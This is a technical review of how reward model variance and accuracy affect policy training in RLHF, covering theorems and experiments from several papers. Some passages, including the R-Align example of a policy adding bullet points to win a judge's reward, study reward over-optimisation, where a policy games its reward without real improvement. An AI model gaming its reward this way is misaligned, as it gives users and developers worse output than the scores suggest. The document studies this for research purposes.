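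The theorem about variance needs no tabular policy and applies to ordinary language models that write one token at a time. Let t be the training time until the average gold score on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount γ. Then

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average runs over the training prompts, with responses sampled from the starting policy. C depends on γ, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value multiplies the minimum time by ten. The proof shows that low variance keeps the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly.

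Low reward variance guarantees slow training, but the bound only sets a minimum training time, so training can still be slow when variance is high. The policy's sensitivity could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. Razin and colleagues give this possibility little weight because variance correlated with reward gains in their experiments.

For tabular policies, the proofs use a stronger bound, in which the minimum time is proportional to 1/√variance. In the three-response example, A's variance is 10,000 times smaller than B's, so its minimum time is 100 times as long under the tabular bound but only about 22 times as long under the general one.

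The theorem about accuracy says that, for any starting policy, there are two reward models with these properties:

- One ranks every pair correctly, yet t is longer than any limit chosen in advance.
- The other ranks almost every pair wrongly, yet t ≤ C′/π(y), where y is a response whose gold score is more than γ above the starting average and π(y) is its starting probability.

The inaccurate reward model gives the maximum score to y and very low scores, in the wrong order, to everything else. If there are 1,000 possible responses, it can be right on as few as 0.2 per cent of pairs. The policy still improves quickly, because y stands out. (The KL coefficient must be small enough to let it.)

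The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are worse.

The simplest way to build the slow reward model is to compress all its scores into a narrow range, as in A. The construction also works if the reward model gives a high score to a response that the policy hardly ever writes. Its scores then cover a normal range overall and only the likely responses have similar scores, so putting it on a common scale with other reward models would not reveal the problem.

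The theorem about starting policies uses two good responses, y₁ and y₂, and two reward models. The first reward model scores y₁ at 1 and everything else at −1, and the second does the same for y₂. A policy that often generates y₁ and almost never y₂ improves quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often generates y₂ and almost never y₁, even if both policies start with the same gold score, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

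The effect of reward model B in the example also depends on the starting policy, but for a different reason. If the policy writes the best response only 0.1 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the first training step under B lowers the gold score because it mostly replaces the middle response with the worst one.

### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia-2.8B policy with ArmoRM as the gold model. They first fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 example responses, then split the UltraFeedback prompts into 33,135 for the reward models and 8,284 for the policy.

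Five reward models started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and differed only in their training pairs. The pairs used on-policy responses, sampled from the starting policy, for 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the prompts. The remaining prompts had off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, written by other models. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

The researchers made a sixth reward model from ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the policy's training prompts. The responses to every prompt kept their order, but on that half their scores became almost equal. The researchers then shifted and scaled every reward model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses, 10 for each of 500 prompts.

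| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

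The policies were trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and three runs for each reward model. The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. Even training on the gold model's own scores was slower at first than training on the best learned reward model.

The reward model trained with no on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained ones, but it ranked the policy's own responses least accurately. Across the experiments, reward models with high off-policy accuracy but low on-policy accuracy were poor to train against and tended to cause over-optimisation. A developer who compared reward models only on a public benchmark of other models' responses could easily choose one of these.

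### How much the variance explains

After one epoch (half a pass through the prompts in this software), the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. This makes sense if variance determines how fast the reward model's own score rises and accuracy determines how much of that rise carries over to the gold score.

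However, these correlations come from six reward models. If the six were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and from about −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51. But the researchers chose the models to differ in variance and accuracy, and built one specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy both fall steadily as the share of on-policy pairs falls. Their correlation is 0.999, so on-policy accuracy would predict the gold score for these five just as well as variance does. On-policy accuracy correlates negatively with the gold score overall (−0.28) only because of the hand-built reward model. That model gives almost no signal on half the prompts, so slow progress is unsurprising, and it isn't clear that ordinary training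 would produce a reward model like it.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The correlations with the increase in gold score after one epoch were:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
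| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Variance alone was a much worse predictor here than in the main experiment. The combined measure remained a good predictor in every version except the one where fine-tuning on UltraFeedback made the policy's responses more like the off-policy ones. In that version, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so differences in variance could explain little.

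The choice of scale may also explain some of the early lead that the reward model with only on-policy pairs had over the gold model. Each reward model's scores had an overall variance of 1, so the gold model's reward variance of 0.256 means that only about 26 per cent of the variation was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't affect RLOO's updates. For the reward model with only on-policy pairs, the same-prompt share was 63 per cent, so its gaps between responses to the same prompt were typically about 1.6 times as wide as the gold model's, while the KL coefficient was the same.

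The "different scaling" version addresses this by giving every reward model the same average variance within prompts. The overall pattern reportedly persisted, but the correlation between the original variance and the gold score fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Once the average variances are equal, the theorem's bound no longer distinguishes the reward models, so the remaining differences must have another source, such as the hand-built reward model having all its variance on half the prompts.

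### Slow training and best-of-n sampling

High reward variance speeds up training, but this advantage may not last. With long training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the gold model, and over-optimisation could make it fall. Razin and colleagues therefore still recommend accuracy as protection against over-optimisation. They argue that their theory fits common practice because developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

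Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with lower KL divergence. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence can therefore reverse their ranking at equal training time. The perfectly accurate reward model needed more steps but less divergence for the same improvement, so someone with enough computing power might reasonably prefer it.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, not their variance, so no reward model can do better there than a perfectly accurate one. In the three-response example, A would be better for best-of-n sampling and B for a short run of policy training.

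### Public reward models and different policies

A further experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. It is more realistic, since the researchers did not build any of the reward models for the purpose. Two of them were GRMs, the design that keeps a text-generation loss. On RewardBench, the four scored 90.9 (GRM-Llama-3B), 88.4 (GRM-Gemma-2B), 74.5 (Tulu-8B) and 65.4 (RM-Gemma-2B). These are the increases in gold score after one pass through the prompts, averaged over three runs:

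| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3B | GRM-Gemma-2B | Tulu-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

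No reward model was best for every policy. GRM-Llama-3B was best for four of the six policies, though one of those leads was within the variation between runs. Tulu-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B despite its much lower benchmark score.

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score. But its on-policy accuracy was only 64 to 68 per cent, compared with 70 to 76 per cent for the others, and little of the increase showed up in the gold score. On Pythia-2.8B, its own score rose by 0.583, twice as much as GRM-Llama-3B's, while the gold score rose by only 0.094, the smallest gain of the four reward models.

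Variance was a poor predictor of which of these reward models was best. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2B had the lowest variance but produced the largest average gain. This is consistent with the theory, which only rules out fast training when the variance is very low. All four public reward models had variances between 0.25 and 0.65, apparently high enough for accuracy to matter more.

When the researchers used GRPO to train the three policies of about 1 billion parameters, Tulu-8B no longer led on Llama-3.2-1B. Its gain there was 0.274, compared with 0.290 for GRM-Gemma-2B. GRPO cancels differences in reward scale, so Tulu-8B's lead under RLOO may have come partly from its wider reward gaps, though one comparison isn't enough to establish this.

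*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives independent evidence that how well a reward model works in training depends on the policy. Some reward models that did not match the policy, or had been trained on prompts unlike the policy's, scored well on the paper's new benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but did worse in PPO than reward models that matched both the policy and its prompts.

### Raising the variance

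Scaling up all the scores by a constant raises their variance and would speed up training if the gradients were exact. When gradients are estimated from a few responses, scaling amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scaling didn't change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and that ensembles might also help, since one member may separate responses that another scores alike. A penalty that narrows the gaps, as one version of BSR does, could slow training.

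GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which widens small gaps whether or not they are meaningful. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem with CLIP and HPS-v2.1, two popular reward models for images that give almost the same score to different images generated from one prompt. Dividing by such a small spread makes the policy optimise for spurious differences, so the reward keeps rising while the images get worse. Low reward variance can therefore slow training or cause over-optimisation, depending on the algorithm.

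*ReDit* (2025) takes the idea further by adding random noise to rewards that have only a few possible values, and reports faster training and better results. The theorem doesn't explain why this would work, because an exact gradient depends only on each response's average reward, which zero-mean noise doesn't change. If the noise helps, it must do so through how training estimates or rescales the gradient.

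Other researchers use variance to choose prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves for a basic policy gradient method that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. This complements the earlier theorem, which limits how fast training can be but doesn't guarantee progress. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The variance is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time and about 0.01 when it is right 1 per cent of the time, so prompts of medium difficulty give the most signal. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies the −1/3 formula to the same problem, but treats it as an estimate of training time when it gives only a minimum.

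### When a wrong score helps

Variance under the starting policy can also mislead, because it may collapse during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, show this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose the best response has a gold score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The policy starts out writing the best response 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 50 per cent and bad ones 49 per cent, which gives an average gold score of −0.08. In a tabular policy trained on the gold scores, the logits initially grow at these rates:

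- Best response: 0.01 × (1 + 0.08) = 0.011
- Mediocre response: 0.50 × (0.8 + 0.08) = 0.44

The mediocre response's logit grows 40 times as fast as the best response's. The policy soon produces little else, its reward variance drops to almost nothing, and training stalls. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one. The initial variance is lower with the wrong score than with the right one, so choosing the reward model with the higher initial variance would mean choosing the one that teaches more slowly.

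Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If q is the starting probability of the best response, training on the gold scores takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) time, while training with the lowest score given to the mediocre response takes at most on the order of 1/q. However, the guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/q, so the best response would have to become ten trillion times rarer to increase the ratio tenfold. The actual delay may be much longer than the guaranteed one, and their simulations show clear stalls.

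Such stalls also occurred in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When each constraint earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. If the reward went only to responses that met both, it could learn both, but in about half of those runs it learned neither.

The same reasoning suggests that some ranking errors are harmless. If a bad response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better one. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that ignores such errors. They tested it with 13 public reward models and four policies, training with RLOO and using ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4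 and was sometimes negative. A strong correlation was harder to find because the reward models' ordinary accuracies ranged only from 78 to 86 per cent.

One of the 13 reward models, based on InternLM2-1.8B, had the sixth-highest accuracy, at 82.8 per cent. It produced the largest gain for OLMo-2-1B, raising the gold score by 0.28. But with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the gold score by 1.95, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by at least 0.35. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's responses to the starting policy's in only 0.9 per cent of comparisons. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure either, since at 85.0 per cent it was higher than that of several reward models that worked well.

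## Reward models of equal accuracy that produce different policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, but that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. One reason is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, while the result of heavy optimisation depends mostly on how the reward model ranks the best responses.

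### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold model

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into 112,400 pairs and trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the training pairs. The swaps overlapped, so training sets with 10 and 15 per cent of their labels swapped disagreed on only 5 per cent of pairs.

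Each of the ten reward models then served as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. Every reward model can score every policy, so ten policies per optimisation method are enough to test all 90 combinations of proxy and gold model. This saves a lot of computing, but the 90 results are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate training runs would. The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers optimised it with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty.

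They measured the loss from using a proxy with this ratio:

(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

Suppose the starting policy has a gold score of 1. Training on the gold model raises it to 3, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.5. The proxy's gain of 1.5 is 0.75 of the gold model's gain of 2. Wen and colleagues call this fraction the normalised drop ratio and use it to measure regret, which is confusing because a higher value means a better policy.

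### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench pairs and tested the policies on the same 2,733 prompts. These are the correlations between a proxy's accuracy and its ratio:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (uses ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

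The last row gives the score for picking the most accurate proxy. The score is 1 if that proxy's policy is the best, 1/2 if it is second best, and so on. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would average 0.31, so accuracy helps, but the most accurate proxy often doesn't produce the best policy.

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh. Accuracy accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in outcomes with best-of-n sampling and 41 per cent with PPO, based on the squared Pearson correlations. But the exact figures are uncertain. In a later test of KL penalties with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation without a penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the earlier test. A penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40.

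They also asked whether accuracy can predict over-optimisation. Under regressional Goodhart with normal noise, a fixed share of any increase in the reward model's score is real improvement. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how this share relates to accuracy, but there is also an exact formula:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The share is 35 per cent at an accuracy of 70 per cent, 65 per cent at 80 and 90 per cent at 90. In the experiments, some reward models were far from this curve. When the gold model was the one trained on unswapped labels, the gold score hardly fell during best-of-n sampling. When it was the one trained with 15 per cent of its labels swapped, the gold score fell noticeably with nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee equal robustness, though Gao and colleagues had suggested that reward models with equal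 held-out loss might be equally robust.

### Which test pairs predict the policy

The relationship also depended on which pairs Wen and colleagues used to measure accuracy. They ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. They suggest that PPO optimises harder, so the policy reaches responses where only the top of the ranking still matters.

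The choice of model used to write the responses mattered less. When all the test responses came from the starting policy, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and 0.65 for PPO. With responses from three other models, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. RewardBench's original mixture of sources gave the highest correlation for best-of-n sampling, 0.75.

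Accuracy on one type of prompt did not always predict the outcome on another. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on any other category correlated at 0.34 at most. Under PPO, even maths accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with the maths outcome, perhaps because training on one type of prompt changes the policy's answers to others. Rewording the test prompts with GPT-4o had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n sampling but steadily weakened it for PPO.

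Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed number of responses to score, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. With a fixed number of human comparisons instead, this advantage mostly disappeared for PPO.

They also tested calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities are from its actual success rate. It had almost no relationship with the outcome under PPO (0.06). This supports the argument by Sun and colleagues that it matters more for a reward model to rank responses correctly than to get the probabilities right.

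### One misranked pair in ten

A small example shows how two reward models with the same accuracy can lead to different policies. Five responses make ten pairs. Suppose one reward model swaps the scores of the two worst responses, and another swaps those of the two best. Both have an accuracy of 90 per cent, and both use exactly the same set of scores:

| Response | Gold score | Bottom two swapped | Top two swapped |
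|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| E | −4 | −1 | −4 |

If the starting policy writes all five equally often, its average gold score is 0. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these gold scores:

| KL coefficient | Trained on gold scores | Bottom two swapped | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
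| 4 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3.76 | 3.74 | 1.11 |

The two reward models are almost equally useful when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the policy mostly writes the response that the reward model ranks first. The mistake about D and E then has little effect because the policy rarely writes either, but the mistake about A and B prevents most of the possible gain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a general version of this. They define a response's gold score as the share of the starting policy's responses it beats, so the scores of those responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They assume the reward model uses the same set of scores but may assign them in the wrong order. The best policy's KL divergence then depends only on the KL coefficient β. If β is 0.1, the usual e^(r/β) weighting gives a response at the top of the reward model's ranking about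 22,000 times the weight of one at the bottom.

Their formula also shows how a reward model with 90 per cent accuracy can lead to over-optimisation. If the model reverses the order of the best 32 per cent of responses, it misranks 10 per cent of all pairs. The average gold score then peaks at about 0.76, at a KL divergence of 1.1, and falls towards 0.68 as optimisation continues. Reversing the worst 32 per cent also misranks 10 per cent of pairs, but the gold score keeps rising towards 1. Real reward models have less regular errors. The theorem also covers only the best policy for each penalty, not how long training takes to reach it.

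### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models of three sizes, from about 60 to 770 million parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models all used Longformer, a language model for long texts, and differed in how long they had been trained. Three separate models then evaluated the policies.

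| Task | Reward model training steps | Reward model accuracy | Evaluator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For every task and policy size, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. But the evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models and made mistakes in 22 to 30 per cent of cases. If a policy trained against a highly accurate reward model scored slightly lower, either the policy was worse or the evaluator misjudged it.

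The accuracy figures are also hard to compare with those in other studies because Chen and colleagues define accuracy as success at binary classification. A factuality model can't have learned much in two training steps, so its 64 per cent accuracy probably comes from always giving the more common answer. If so, a model at 64 per cent has learned nothing about factuality, and one at 77 per cent has learned a moderate amount.

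Chance could produce the same pattern. The researchers looked for the highest point across many reward models and training lengths, and they list a single random seed in their settings. If ten reward models were equally good, the most accurate one would rank first by chance only one time in ten.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward models that produced the best policies gave more varied rewards, which helped the policy explore. This would fit the finding that low reward variance slows training. However, on the factuality task, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one, so the explanation fits only two of the three tasks. The experiments support the conclusion that the reward model with the highest test accuracy may not produce the best policy, but they don't establish that accuracy becomes harmful beyond some point.

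### Better reward models on cleaned data

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, concluded the opposite, that better reward models lead to better policies. They first cleaned HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs for which at least three verdicts agreed. They also removed pairs with toxic preferred answers, identical responses or an empty response.

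The cleaning removed only about 5 per cent of the training pairs. The much larger change was in the labels, since GPT-4's label differed from the human one on 29 per cent of the remaining pairs. The cleaned data therefore reflects GPT-4's preferences as well as people's, and accuracy on it partly means agreement with GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

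| Reward model | Accuracy | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses | Humans: wins | Humans: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 56% | 33% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 62% | 30% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 78% | 22% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 79% | 16% | 80% | 2% |

The policies rank in the same order as their reward models' accuracy, though four reward models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The sizes of the gains match accuracy poorly. Ziya and Pythia differ by less than 2 points in accuracy, but their policies differ by 22 points in human win rate. Starling is 6 points more accurate than Pythia, but its policy has the same human win rate, with fewer losses. On helpfulness prompts, a larger reward model, Starling-34B, even scored the Pythia-trained policy higher, although Starling-7B was 8 points more accurate than Pythia on those prompts.

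The same pattern appeared with PRO, a method that fine-tunes a policy on responses ranked by a reward model. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on rankings from Starling-34B, which had 80 per cent accuracy, to the one trained on rankings from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which had 59 per cent.

Both studies cover reward models with accuracies from about 45 to 78 per cent, but they answer different questions. Liu and colleagues mostly compare reward models whose accuracies are far apart, and a model that does worse than guessing obviously provides a poor training signal. Chen and colleagues' claim concerns the top of the range, where Liu and colleagues have only one close comparison, with mixed results. Both sets of findings are compatible with policies that improve as accuracy rises from poor to moderate, after which other properties of the reward model matter more.

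The correlation between accuracy and the outcome also depends on how much the reward models differ in accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 across a wide range of reward models. If the spread in accuracy halves while everything else stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.49, and at a quarter of the spread it is 0.27. In a further test, Wen and colleagues similarly found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data, which were very alike, than among Qwen2.5 reward models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy therefore helps least when a developer is choosing between several good reward models.

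### Designing tests around over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test sets that would predict the outcome better. They compared 14 public reward models on maths problems, where answers can be judged by correctness instead of by disputed human preferences.

Kim and colleagues calculated a number, γ, for each reward model from best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 responses. They fitted the OpenAI best-of-n formula to two curves, one for selection by the true standard and one for selection by the reward model, and divided the area between the curves by the area under the true-standard curve. A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true standard. They call γ the degree of over-optimisation, but a reward model that never helps would also have a high γ, even if performance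 never fell.

γ predicted performance after PPO well, with an r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7. Measuring it takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that gives similar results. They tried 16 designs, including these, with a maths-trained policy:

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | What counts as success | r² with γ |
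|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 without RLHF | Ranking one pair | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | Ranking one pair | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Qwen1.5-7B | Ranking one pair | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Ranking one pair | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One solution in three styles | Beating all three | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Beating all nine | 0.94 |
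| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every correct one beating every wrong one | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's maths section, where human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. When solutions differ this much, a reward model can tell them apart by length or style without checking the maths. In the best designs, correct and wrong solutions look alike, come from many models and are compared several at a time.

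Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test only to match γ. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for performance after PPO, while another exceeded 0.83. γ comes from best-of-n sampling, so a test that matches it closely may suit that method better than PPO. The strict tests, which require every comparison to be right, predicted best-of-n results well, but tests that average over pairs predicted PPO results better.

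This difference is uncertain because it is based on 14 reward models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.37 to 0.91. The warning is still sensible, because a good test for one training method may not be good for another. In a smaller check with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, their design also predicted results on code and safety better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did.

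### Further evidence from 2026

When Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy, they also tried giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely writes. In theory, errors on rare responses hardly affect training, but the theorem requires those responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so it may not apply to long runs. The weighting did not consistently help. The choice of test data mattered more, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training.

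*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older test sets. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

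The clearest recent case of equal accuracy and different policies involves two judges, reward models that write out their reasoning and then a verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of them under the same conditions:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
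| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Policy's benchmark average during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it did not reveal the difference between the policies. Lai and colleagues attribute that difference to correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons. For example, a judge might prefer a comforting answer to an upset user because it has bullet points. A policy trained against that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming any more comforting. Of the correct verdicts, 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's had unsound reasons, compared with 20 to 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

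This explanation fits the collapse, but a comparison of two judges isn't enough to establish it, especially since they also differed in size and training. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the measure partly reflects how similar a judge's reasons are to Gemini's. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict.

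## Human votes on policies trained with different reward models

Gold-model experiments can't show whether people would also prefer the policies that the gold model scores highest. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model, then had visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, vote on the answers. Policies tended to do better if their reward model agreed more often with earlier votes on the site. But there were only nine policies, and two of them account for most of this correlation.

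### From nine reward models to nine policies

The reward models had between 7 and 340 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent ones that did well on *RewardBench* (2024), expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. Every policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and went through the same steps:

1. The researchers collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 500 from the MATH problem set.
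2. The starting policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness to make them more diverse.
3. The reward model scored all 16. Its top response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The draw was the same for every reward model.
4. DPO trained a copy of the starting policy on the resulting 8,000 pairs, in batches of 64.

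DPO uses only information about which response won, so differences in reward scale can't have made the comparison unfair. For the same reason, the experiment can't test whether low reward variance slows training.

### How people ranked the policies

About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes between 10 and 16 September 2024. For each vote, a user typed a prompt, saw answers from two unnamed models and chose between them. The comparisons included only the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, and each model appeared in about 2,030 of them. Frick and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate Arena scores from the votes.

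The table shows these scores beside three tests of the reward models themselves. Human-preference accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with earlier Arena votes, and correctness accuracy is how often it preferred a right answer to a wrong one. The last column shows the Spearman correlation between each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known chatbots and the human ranking.

| Reward model | Arena score (95% interval) | Human-preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Chatbot ranking |
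|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 |
| Athene-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 |
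| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 |

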